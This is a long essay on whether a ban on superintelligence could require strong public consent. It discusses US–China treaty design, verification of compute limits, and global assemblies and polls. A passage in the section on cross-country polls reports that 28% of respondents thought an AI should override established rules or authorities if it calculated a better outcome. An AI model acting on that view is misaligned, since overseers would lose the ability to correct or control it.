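A constraint at home can sometimes help a government negotiate abroad. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a "two-level game", in which negotiators must reach a deal with another government and then get it accepted at home. If a legislature would approve only a few possible deals, its negotiator can turn down a bad offer by truthfully saying that it would never pass. A dictator can't make that argument as easily, because everyone knows he could force the deal through. But the constraint may also leave no deal that both sides would accept.

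An American president could use a buy-in condition as leverage by telling Xi that voters would never accept a deal that let China build superintelligence while the United States waited. But this works only if the condition limits which deals the United States can accept. If American law stops development regardless of what China does, the president has already given away what China would most want in return for stopping, and would have to bargain with something else, such as access to chips or trade.

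The condition could be more useful for convincing China that the United States had stopped. James Fearon argued in 1994 that leaders who make a public commitment and then back down suffer politically at home, an effect he called "audience costs". He expected the effect to be stronger in democracies, making their commitments more believable. Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect that an American halt concealed a continuing project. They might suspect this less if only strong public support could lift the ban, because a president who broke it would risk exposure by journalists, courts and the laboratories' own staff.

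Later research gives reason for caution. Jessica Weeks pointed out in 2008 that powerful insiders can punish leaders in many autocracies too, and Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard found in 2011 that audience costs seldom mattered much in real crises. Trump left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 and suffered no obvious political damage at home. The Senate never ratified that agreement, so a law would be harder to abandon, but Congress could still repeal a law if people became frightened enough of China.

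Congress could try to keep its bargaining power by making the American ban conditional. The ban might lapse, for example, if China trained a model above a certain size. This would address much of Amodei's worry and give China a reason to stay below that size. But the American public would then have a veto only for as long as China's leaders chose to stay below it.

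## Can a treaty apply the condition to a state that does not ask its people?

A treaty banning both countries could replace an American ban that depends on China's behaviour. The treaty would have to set out how the ban ends. If the ban could end only with strong public support, the Chinese government would be promising to obtain its people's agreement first, and other governments would need a way to check that it had.

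### Treaties bind governments that ask nobody

International law allows treaties that nobody voted for. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which contains the main rules on treaties, lets heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers act for their countries without proving that anyone authorised them. Its preamble describes treaties as a way for nations to cooperate "whatever their constitutional and social systems".

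The convention's grounds for invalidating a treaty include fraud, bribing a negotiator, threats of force and conflict with a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that no treaty may override it. Lack of popular consent is not among them. A lawyer could argue that a treaty made without popular consent conflicts with a peremptory norm, because the UN's International Law Commission included the right of self-determination in its 2022 list of these norms. But governments have mostly applied that right to colonies and occupied territories, and if it required a free vote, many treaties with autocracies would be void.

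Under China's 1990 law on concluding treaties, the State Council examines a signed treaty and sends it to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which decides whether to ratify it. The president then ratifies it as the committee decided. The same procedure applies to amending or leaving a treaty. *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People’s Republic of China* (2023), as published by China Daily, also gives the full congress the power to ratify or denounce treaties.

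In China, regulations from 2022 require officials to report treaties that affect vital national interests to the Communist Party's Central Committee before concluding them. The 2026 legislative plan of the National People's Congress Standing Committee also commits it to Party leadership in every part of its legislative work. Its vote to ratify a treaty would therefore show that China's leaders agreed to it, but would be very little evidence that anyone else did.

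Americans don't vote on treaties either, but they elect the Senate, which must approve a treaty by a two-thirds vote. The convention lets governments write a requirement to consult the public into a particular treaty, but it doesn't impose one on any country.

### What the Soviet Union let inspectors see

Arms control with the Soviet Union shows that a closed government can agree to give up weapons and let foreigners check that it has. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Soviet citizens had no part in the decision, and their first contested national election was more than a year away. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. American inspectors stationed outside a missile factory in Votkinsk checked what left it for 13 years.

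Some arms treaties could be checked without inspectors entering the country. The 1972 treaty on missile defences relied on satellites and other remote sensors. In 1983 American satellites detected a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one, and in 1989 Soviet leaders admitted the violation. The Soviet biological weapons programme was much harder to detect, because the treaty it broke had no inspections and a laboratory that grows anthrax can look like one that makes vaccines. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

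The United States was the party that withdrew from both the missile defence treaty, in 2002, and the INF Treaty, in 2019. It blamed Russian violations for the second withdrawal.

### Chips leave traces, but agreement doesn't

Training a large AI model is more like building the radar than growing the anthrax. The 2026 MIRI conference paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a ban led by the United States and China that relies on this similarity. It would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations (single steps of arithmetic), about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs above 10²² operations would need approval and monitoring. Inspectors would also watch any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost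 about $500,000 in 2025.

At half their top speed, 16 of those chips would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations. A cheater would therefore need a far larger cluster, which would require chip suppliers, a large electricity supply and a building that gives off heat. Intelligence agencies know how to look for all of these.

Research is closer to the anthrax example. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms each year reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third of what it was. After four years of such progress, a developer could do with about 1.2 × 10²² operations what now takes 10²⁴. Their proposal therefore restricts research too, and inspectors would check compliance partly by interviewing scientists.

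The longer 2025 version of the paper, which contains a full draft agreement, lets the scientist's own government sit in on these interviews. A Chinese researcher might say very little with an official in the room. The draft offers whistleblowers anonymity and asylum to try to compensate for this. Surprise inspections are another weakness because they need the approval of both the United States and China. Either government could refuse to open its own sites, though the other could still monitor them with satellites and spies.

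Checking consent depends almost entirely on people speaking freely, whereas a halt can be checked partly by other means. Satellites can't detect whether a farmer in Anhui has heard the case against superintelligence or would dare to repeat it. Outsiders would need to know what censors had deleted, what had happened to critics and how individuals had answered when consulted. At present, a foreign organisation must hire a licensed Chinese firm and get official approval to run even an ordinary opinion survey in China.

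Governments have written public consent into a treaty before, with poor results. In 1962 the Netherlands agreed to hand over western New Guinea to Indonesia, which promised that the inhabitants could later decide whether to stay part of Indonesia. The treaty said all adults could take part. In 1969 Indonesian officials selected about 1,025 people from a population of some 800,000, and those selected voted unanimously to stay. A UN envoy recorded reservations, but the General Assembly only took note of the result.

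Thirty years later Indonesia let the UN run a secret ballot in East Timor, and 78.5% voted for a path to independence despite violence by militias. Outsiders can run an honest vote if they control the registration, the ballots and the count. But Indonesia's dictator had fallen the year before, which suggests that a government willing to allow such a vote may already be loosening its control.

### How a treaty could fail inside China

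Even the physical checks would depend partly on Chinese officials. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models, enforced by politically independent national regulators. China has no such regulators, because its agencies follow the leadership's priorities. A company with political connections could gradually persuade them to overlook a test result or an under-reported training run.

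Local officials might also hide violations from Beijing. Under the 2013 clean-air plan, some officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and switched off monitors to protect local industry, until the central government sent its own inspectors. A city could likewise delay an inspection of an AI company it sees as its champion. The company might meanwhile train several models just below the limit and merge them into a stronger one.

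Beijing could fix much of this if it wanted the treaty to work. Central inspectors outrank local officials, and the Party has committees inside many technology companies. China's civil nuclear industry is an encouraging precedent, since international inspectors work there alongside Chinese agencies that are competent but not independent. The leadership's commitment is harder to secure, and it might weaken once China could make enough of its own advanced chips and no longer feared losing foreign ones.

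Central inspection would not work for consent, however. Beijing sent inspectors to Hebei because it wanted to know how dirty the air was. If the leadership wanted the public to approve superintelligence, county officials who reported 95% support would be telling it what it hoped to hear, and no Chinese inspector outranks it.

### Who could end the ban in the published designs?

Scher and colleagues quote the Statement's demand for "strong public buy-in" in their introduction, but they don't include it in their suggested conditions for lifting the ban. Those conditions are a research field with years of success in making AI do what people intend, agreement that its methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a development project under global monitoring. World leaders might add other requirements, for example on unemployment or the concentration of power.

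In the draft agreement, an Executive Council makes the decision, beginning with two members, the United States and China. Both must agree to any amendment. Other countries can make suggestions and attend a review conference every three years, but they cannot vote unless they join the council.

The council could also loosen the ban on superintelligence without formally ending it. A technical body can change the limits on training unless a council member vetoes the change. If both governments kept accepting higher limits, developers could get very close to superintelligence without anyone announcing a decision that the public could debate.

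There is a reasonable case for leaving public buy-in out of the treaty. The paper's agreement is meant to be one that the United States and China might both sign, and China could refuse if it demanded free votes. A government can also leave the agreement with a year's notice if it believes its supreme interests are at stake. It would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and other members could sabotage or even bomb a new project, but a clause that China hated would still give it a reason to leave.

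The two-member council would help with the buy-in condition, though the paper doesn't mention this. Congress could forbid the American member to vote for lifting the ban until the American public strongly supported lifting it. China could not then lawfully restart by publishing a survey, because the ban could only end for both countries at once. That would answer much of the complaint that buy-in constrains only democracies. It would also give American voters a veto over Chinese AI, which would benefit the Chinese public without giving them a say. Beijing would probably want something in return for accepting that veto.

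### Four rules for lifting a ban

A treaty could deal with the Chinese public in at least four ways. It could require the same free vote in every member country, or accept a different substitute for that vote from each type of state. It could leave the decision to governments. Or it could keep the ban in place until every major public can be consulted freely.

Suppose the ban has held for ten years, and scientists agree that a particular design for superintelligence is safe. The American and Chinese governments both want to build it. If people had heard both sides and could answer without fear, 60% of Americans would be in favour, but only 40% of people in China would be. Beijing announces that 90% of its people support the project. Assume the treaty counts only these two publics and sets the bar for strong support at 60%.

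| Rule | What happens | Who could block | Who could cheat | What democracies would give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same free vote everywhere | Ban stays if China's vote is honest | Either public, or a government that refuses to hold the vote | A government that controls the campaign or the count | The right to proceed once their own voters agree |
| Accepted substitutes | Depends on who judges China's substitute | The judge, or either public if the judge is honest | Beijing by rigging the substitute, Washington by accepting it | An equal standard for every country |
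| Governments ratify | Ban ends | Either government | Nobody would need to | Any guarantee that the public has agreed |
| No lifting while a major public can't be asked | Ban stays | Beijing, by changing nothing | A government that relaxes its controls only briefly | The benefits of safe superintelligence, perhaps for decades |

Requiring the same free vote everywhere is the fairest rule in principle, but China's government would have to permit a national campaign against a project its leaders supported, which is hard to imagine. It might refuse to sign, or sign and then allow one month of debate after ten years of one-sided news. Observers at polling stations would then see an orderly vote but not the years of one-sided news before it.

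As a less demanding substitute, China might offer a deliberative poll of 500 people from across the country, like the one in Zeguo but with foreign experts choosing half of the briefing material. The margin of error would be about 4 points, small enough to tell 40% support from 60%. Beijing could still cheat by choosing the participants or frightening them. Washington might let it, because in this scenario the American government also wants to build superintelligence and would have little reason to question a convenient Chinese result. The judges should therefore come from countries that would gain little from lifting the ban.

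Leaving the decision to governments is the easiest rule to negotiate, but it ends the ban against the wishes of most people in China. The American majority doesn't affect the outcome either. Even if only 30% of Americans were in favour, the two governments could still go ahead unless Congress had barred the American representative from agreeing.

Delaying superintelligence until people in every country can freely say whether they want it would protect people in China best, and anyone who wants a very long ban may not mind the wait. But Beijing would probably see this as a demand for a different political system, and China's leaders could hold back an American project just by suppressing public opinion at home. Someone would also have to decide whether electoral autocracies such as India meet the standard.

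Accepting substitutes for a free vote looks like the most workable of the four options, as long as neither government judges the evidence or can restart alone. Substitutes are clearly worse than a free vote, and Beijing might reject them too, but even a perfect clause would achieve little if China didn't sign the treaty.

### How far the two governments have got

Current talks are at a much earlier stage. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in September that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue, even though President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. At a summit in Washington days later, they agreed to continue the dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what information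 the two sides would share. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* found no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups.

The US and Chinese governments use different terms for what they are discussing. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council on an "AI Dialogue". Since Washington now applies its term to all AI, an American promise about superintelligence could refer to any AI system, including a chatbot.

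Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on guardrails that some reports called "joint" and others "minimum". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) adds that they discussed superintelligence without defining it, and that Washington had tightened its chip restrictions just before the meeting. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) suggests that they remained far apart.

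The most specific result concerned weapons. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports the US treasury secretary's claim that both leaders want humans involved in every military decision that uses AI. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how this would work.

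The draft agreement comes with a hypothetical six-stage path to a ban. The second stage includes secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs, and the third adds limits on training. The September channel is a small part of the second stage. None of the six stages includes a vote or any other test of public support.

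## Could the world's public be asked instead of each nation's?

A treaty that required honest votes in the United States and China would still leave out nearly four fifths of humanity. A farmer in Kenya, for example, would have no say in whether anyone built a superintelligence that could kill her. One way to include her is to treat the world as a single public and ask everyone, or a fair sample, the same question.

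### Should everyone at risk have a say?

In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argues that nationality is only a rough guide to who should vote on a decision. It works fairly well because people who live near each other usually affect each other. But a government's fishing quota, which binds only its own crews, also affects foreign crews fishing the same stock. If everyone with an interest at stake should get a vote, the foreign crews should get one too.

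Deciding who counts as affected is harder. If American voters rejected a superintelligence project, the project would harm nobody in Kenya, so Kenyans would seem to have had no claim to vote. If Americans approved it, Kenyans would have had a claim, so nobody could draw up the list of voters until after the vote. Goodin avoids this problem by including everyone whom any possible result could affect, which for superintelligence means everyone alive.

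He accepts that this principle means "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". Because that is impossible, he suggests that international law could compensate people harmed by others' decisions. Compensation might satisfy the foreign fishing crews, but nobody could pay it after human extinction. People therefore have a stronger claim than usual to be asked beforehand about superintelligence.

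A world vote on superintelligence need not lead to world votes on Kenyan schools. *Democratically Binding* (Goodin, 2011) argues that an ideal democracy could give anyone a vote but should still limit what people vote on. The principle of subsidiarity suggests a similar limit, since it leaves each decision to the lowest level of government that can handle it effectively. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) applies this principle to AI. Under subsidiarity, Kenya would still run its own schools, but superintelligence could go to a world vote because Kenya can't protect its people from one built in California.

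Fairness is another argument for a global agreement. Without one, every country would share the risk of superintelligence, while one or two might keep most of the benefits. A UN scientific panel reported that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15% (summarised in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The first country to build superintelligence might also stop others from building it. The benefits could still spread, since a drug designed in California can cure someone in Nairobi, but Kenyans would depend on the builder's goodwill. A binding promise to share the benefits would answer much of this complaint but would not reduce the risk.

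Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, describe the principle's appeal as the simple idea that people affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it. Rost reports a more demanding argument, that building superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent would be an impermissible imposition. If every individual had to consent, one refusal among eight billion people would block it permanently. But a ban would also affect everyone, including patients whom a safe superintelligence might have cured. A vote is a compromise between these claims, though the losing side would still have to live with a result it opposed.

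### There is no world electorate

No one has ever held a world referendum, and organising one would be an enormous task. India's 2024 general election, the largest in history, had about 970 million registered voters and took six weeks. The world has roughly six times that many adults, many of them in countries that are at war or lack reliable lists of residents.

Electing a world parliament would be at least as hard. *The Global Climate Assembly*, a book chapter on global deliberation, points out that China has no history of competitive national elections and might see such a parliament as a threat to its sovereignty. Voters would also struggle to hold such distant representatives to account.

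Since 2007, campaigners have proposed a UN parliamentary assembly whose first members could come from national parliaments. This would avoid a world election, but China could fill its seats from the National People's Congress, which the Communist Party controls.

A world majority could also override small peoples. If most of humanity wanted superintelligence, Pacific islanders would have to accept the danger however strongly they objected. Americans could be overridden too, since they are only about 4% of the world's population. This is a serious objection to a simple majority, but leaving the decision to one government or company is worse in this respect, because that government or company could override almost everyone.

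### A hundred people chosen by lottery

A much smaller group can stand in for the world if organisers choose it at random. In 2021 a network of civil society groups tried this with the Global Assembly, which discussed climate change. Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly* describes how the organisers used a NASA database of where people live to draw 100 points on the map by lottery. A local organisation near each point then recruited four to six candidates. From these 675 people, a second lottery chose one person per point, so that the group roughly matched the world's population by sex, age, education and views on climate change.

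The 100 points fell in 49 countries. *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) lists 18 in China, 18 in India and five in the United States. At least 59 were in countries that V-Dem now classes as autocracies. None was in the six Gulf monarchies, which have so few people that a fair lottery for 100 places would miss all of them about half the time.

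Ninety-eight people took part in 20 online sessions totalling 68 hours, according to Global Assembly's *Facilitation Guide of the 2021 Core Assembly*. They called on governments to keep global warming to 1.5°C. *Global Assembly demands climate action* (2021) describes how members, including workers from India, China and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, presented their declaration at the UN climate summit in Glasgow. The assembly showed that people with very different lives, many of whom spoke no English, could study a hard subject together, but it had little visible effect on the negotiations.

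The experts also seem to have shaped what members discussed. About a third of those chosen had told recruiters they did not think climate change was a global crisis, yet Curato and colleagues found no climate denial in the discussions they analysed. Members may simply have learned more, but they watched recorded talks by experts and had few chances to question them. Some came to treat the facilitators as teachers. This is a modest problem for climate change, where the basic science is settled, but an assembly on superintelligence would need experts who disagreed with each other, and time to question them.

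A second global assembly, on climate and food security, met in early 2026. Democracy Without Borders describes a plan for 105 members and 42 hours of online discussion. Campaigners want something similar for AI. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) lists options including an independent global assembly and regional panels that would feed the public's views into scientific reports and summits. Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026) reports that in March 2026 others were preparing a proposal for a citizens' track at the UN's talks on AI.

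### What polls across countries have found

Polls can reach more people than assemblies, but they usually give participants less time to think. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tries to offer both reach and time to think in its Global Dialogues, which combine survey questions with AI-assisted discussion and translation. *Democracy and AI*, the nonprofit's review of its work in 2025, reports six rounds with more than 10,000 participants in over 70 countries. A later round, on sharing the wealth from AI, had 1,041 participants in 64 countries, according to the nonprofit's *Built on Shared Knowledge*.

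Meta, the British and American AI safety institutes, and others used the findings, but none of the three had promised to do what the participants wanted. The answers also give reason to doubt that the world would refuse superintelligence. 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their local elected representatives, and 28% thought an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated that this would lead to a better outcome.

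*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports the best recent comparison of what people want from AI rules, a December 2025 survey experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each respondent saw pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in warfare, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international, so the researchers could measure how much each feature affected people's choices.

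Across the seven countries, proposals that put safety first had a 12-point advantage over those that put innovation first. The preferences for government over company rules and for international over national ones were only about a quarter as strong. People in China also leaned towards safety, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Indians preferred safety only modestly. China and India have about 35% of the world's people, so a world vote would give great weight to publics that seem less cautious than Britain's or Germany's.

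People in China were also the only ones who preferred national rules, while Americans showed no clear preference. The publics of the two countries with the most advanced AI industries therefore seem the least keen to share control over AI. The survey used an online panel, included no Gulf monarchy and did not ask about superintelligence, so it can't show how any of these countries would vote on it.

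The UN Development Programme's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025) had wider coverage, with 21 countries that hold 63% of the world's population. No 21 countries could reach that share without both China and India, so the survey must have included China. Even a UN body, then, can ask people there about AI, or at least about today's AI.

### What the UN can and can't decide

The UN General Assembly is the closest thing to a world parliament, but governments cast the votes. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI without a vote in March 2024. Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that the resolution called on countries to stop using AI systems that can't comply with human rights law. Such resolutions are recommendations, so no laboratory had to comply.

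Agreement has since become harder to reach. On November 25, 2026, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)). The United States, the European Union and Japan were among those that opposed it. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no guaranteed funding to take part in the next round of UN talks.

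*UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) links the vote to China's campaign for AI rules centred on the UN. China has a fair point about representation, since a UN advisory body found that 118 of 193 member states took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives. But Beijing can support a larger role for the UN without giving its own citizens any new power, because its diplomats vote on their behalf. Agreeing to a worldwide vote of individuals would be a much greater concession.

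The UN also has two newer bodies for AI. Its scientific panel has 40 members from every region and is co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio. The panel published its first report in July 2026, and chose not to recommend policies for fear of making its evidence political. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva the same month, with all 193 member states invited along with companies and civil society groups. It will meet in New York in May 2027, but has no mandate to continue after that.

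More than 1,500 written submissions came in before the Geneva meeting. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group of submitters to put building up countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. People who write to the UN are not a random sample of the public, but the difference is a reason not to assume that governments' votes reflect what their people want.

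### The arithmetic of a world vote

The voting rule could decide the result. According to Nord and colleagues, only 26% of the world's people live in democracies. Even if all of them supported superintelligence, a world majority would require about another 24% of humanity, or roughly one in three people living under autocracy.

India's classification affects these figures but not the conclusion. If India counted as a democracy, the democracies would still have only about 44% of the world's people, even if all of them agreed. Adding Indonesia and Mexico, which V-Dem places so close to the boundary that they might be democracies, would bring the total to about 49%. According to Our World in Data, the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, so the democracies would have had a narrow majority in 2016.

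Giving each state one vote produces a closer result. V-Dem counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies, so the democracies would fall three votes short of a majority. But this rule would let the 97 least populous UN members, which have less than 4% of the world's people, outvote the other 96.

A double majority requires most people and most states to agree. Switzerland uses a version of this to amend its constitution, with cantons in place of states. The table is based on V-Dem's 179 countries and on the unrealistic assumption that all democracies or all autocracies vote together to lift a ban on superintelligence.

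| Rule for lifting the ban | Only democracies in favour | Only autocracies in favour | Who could keep the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of people | Fails with 26% | Passes with 74% | Half of humanity |
| Majority of states | Fails with 87 of 179 | Passes with 92 of 179 | 90 states |
| Majority of both | Fails on both counts | Passes on both counts | Half of humanity or 90 states |
| Two thirds of both | Fails on both counts | Passes on people, fails on states | A third of humanity or 60 states |

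A two-thirds double majority would protect the democracies from a united autocratic bloc, which an ordinary double majority would not. It also fits the demand for "strong" support better than a bare majority does. However, it could let 60 governments representing very few people deny everyone else the benefits of a superintelligence that scientists had judged safe.

The weight of each person's vote could also depend on how much they have at stake, an idea Angell and Huseby examine in *The All Affected Principle*. Everyone would lose their life in an extinction, which argues for equal votes. Someone who also expected to lose her job might claim a larger vote, but then officials would have to decide how much each person stood to lose.

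All these rules depend on an honest count. Suppose 60% of people in democracies and 40% of people in autocracies support superintelligence, so true world support is about 45%. If China falsely reported 90% support and every other country reported honestly, the world total would rise to about 54%, and a majority vote would lift the ban. China's government could therefore change the total more than the entire American public could, since the total would fall by only 2.5 points if every American supporter switched to opposing superintelligence.

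### The problem comes back in each country

Someone still has to find the participants in China or the Gulf, give them both sides of the argument and keep them safe afterwards. Local hosts for the Global Assembly had trouble recruiting people even to discuss climate change. Some in authoritarian states found it hard to approach strangers about an online political event, and several hosts elsewhere, because of the pandemic or crime, chose people they already knew. In a country where citizens distrust such invitations, the people who accept are likely to be unusually bold or unusually close to the authorities.

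Foreign surveys in China need official approval, so officials can object to a question before anyone answers it. They do allow some fairly sensitive subjects, such as AI in policing and warfare, which Lundgren and Tallberg's survey in China covered. A question about whether China should abandon a superintelligence project that Xi Jinping had endorsed would be harder to get approved. In the Gulf, pollsters often need permits too, and may have to go through employers to reach migrants who live in company housing.

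Online meetings are also vulnerable to interference. The Global Assembly met on Zoom. In 2020, US prosecutors charged a Zoom employee in China with helping to shut down meetings that commemorated the Tiananmen Square massacre.

### Meeting abroad or answering anonymously

Organisers could fly a random sample of Chinese citizens to Geneva or Nairobi. Participants could read uncensored material, question experts from both sides and vote by secret ballot, with no official in the room. This would avoid many of the problems of a discussion held under Chinese government supervision.

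The Chinese government decides who gets a passport, so it could quietly keep anyone it distrusted out of an assembly held abroad. It could also punish participants when they returned home. In 2019 a court in Wuhan sentenced a student to six months in prison for tweets mocking Xi that he had posted while studying in Minnesota. Even if votes were secret, the others in a six-person discussion group would hear what each participant said. Participants might therefore stay silent in the discussions, which are the main reason to hold an assembly instead of a poll.

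Anonymous answers from home would be cheaper and safer. A pollster could use a list experiment, or reach people through software that gets round China's internet controls. But the people who use such software are not typical, and a pollster running a fully anonymous poll can't tell a farmer in Anhui from an official with 50 accounts. To check that each respondent is real and is the person the lottery chose, someone usually needs a list of names. An outside body could keep the list separate from the answers, but respondents in China would have to trust a foreign organisation to keep it secret.

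Pollsters can more easily get candid answers about the Gulf from migrants. They could interview builders and drivers who have returned to Kerala or Dhaka from the UAE and can no longer be dismissed by an Emirati employer. Those who hope to go back might still be careful about what they say, and Emirati citizens have no equivalent way to speak from outside the country.

A world poll could sometimes reach a clear result without polling the least free countries. Closed autocracies such as China and Saudi Arabia have 28% of the world's people. If more than about 70% of everyone else supported superintelligence, there would be a world majority for it even if every person in a closed autocracy opposed it. If support elsewhere were below about 30%, there would be no majority even if all of them supported it. But leaving these countries out would give 2.3 billion people no say in a decision that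 could kill them, and the reason for asking the whole world was to give such people a say.
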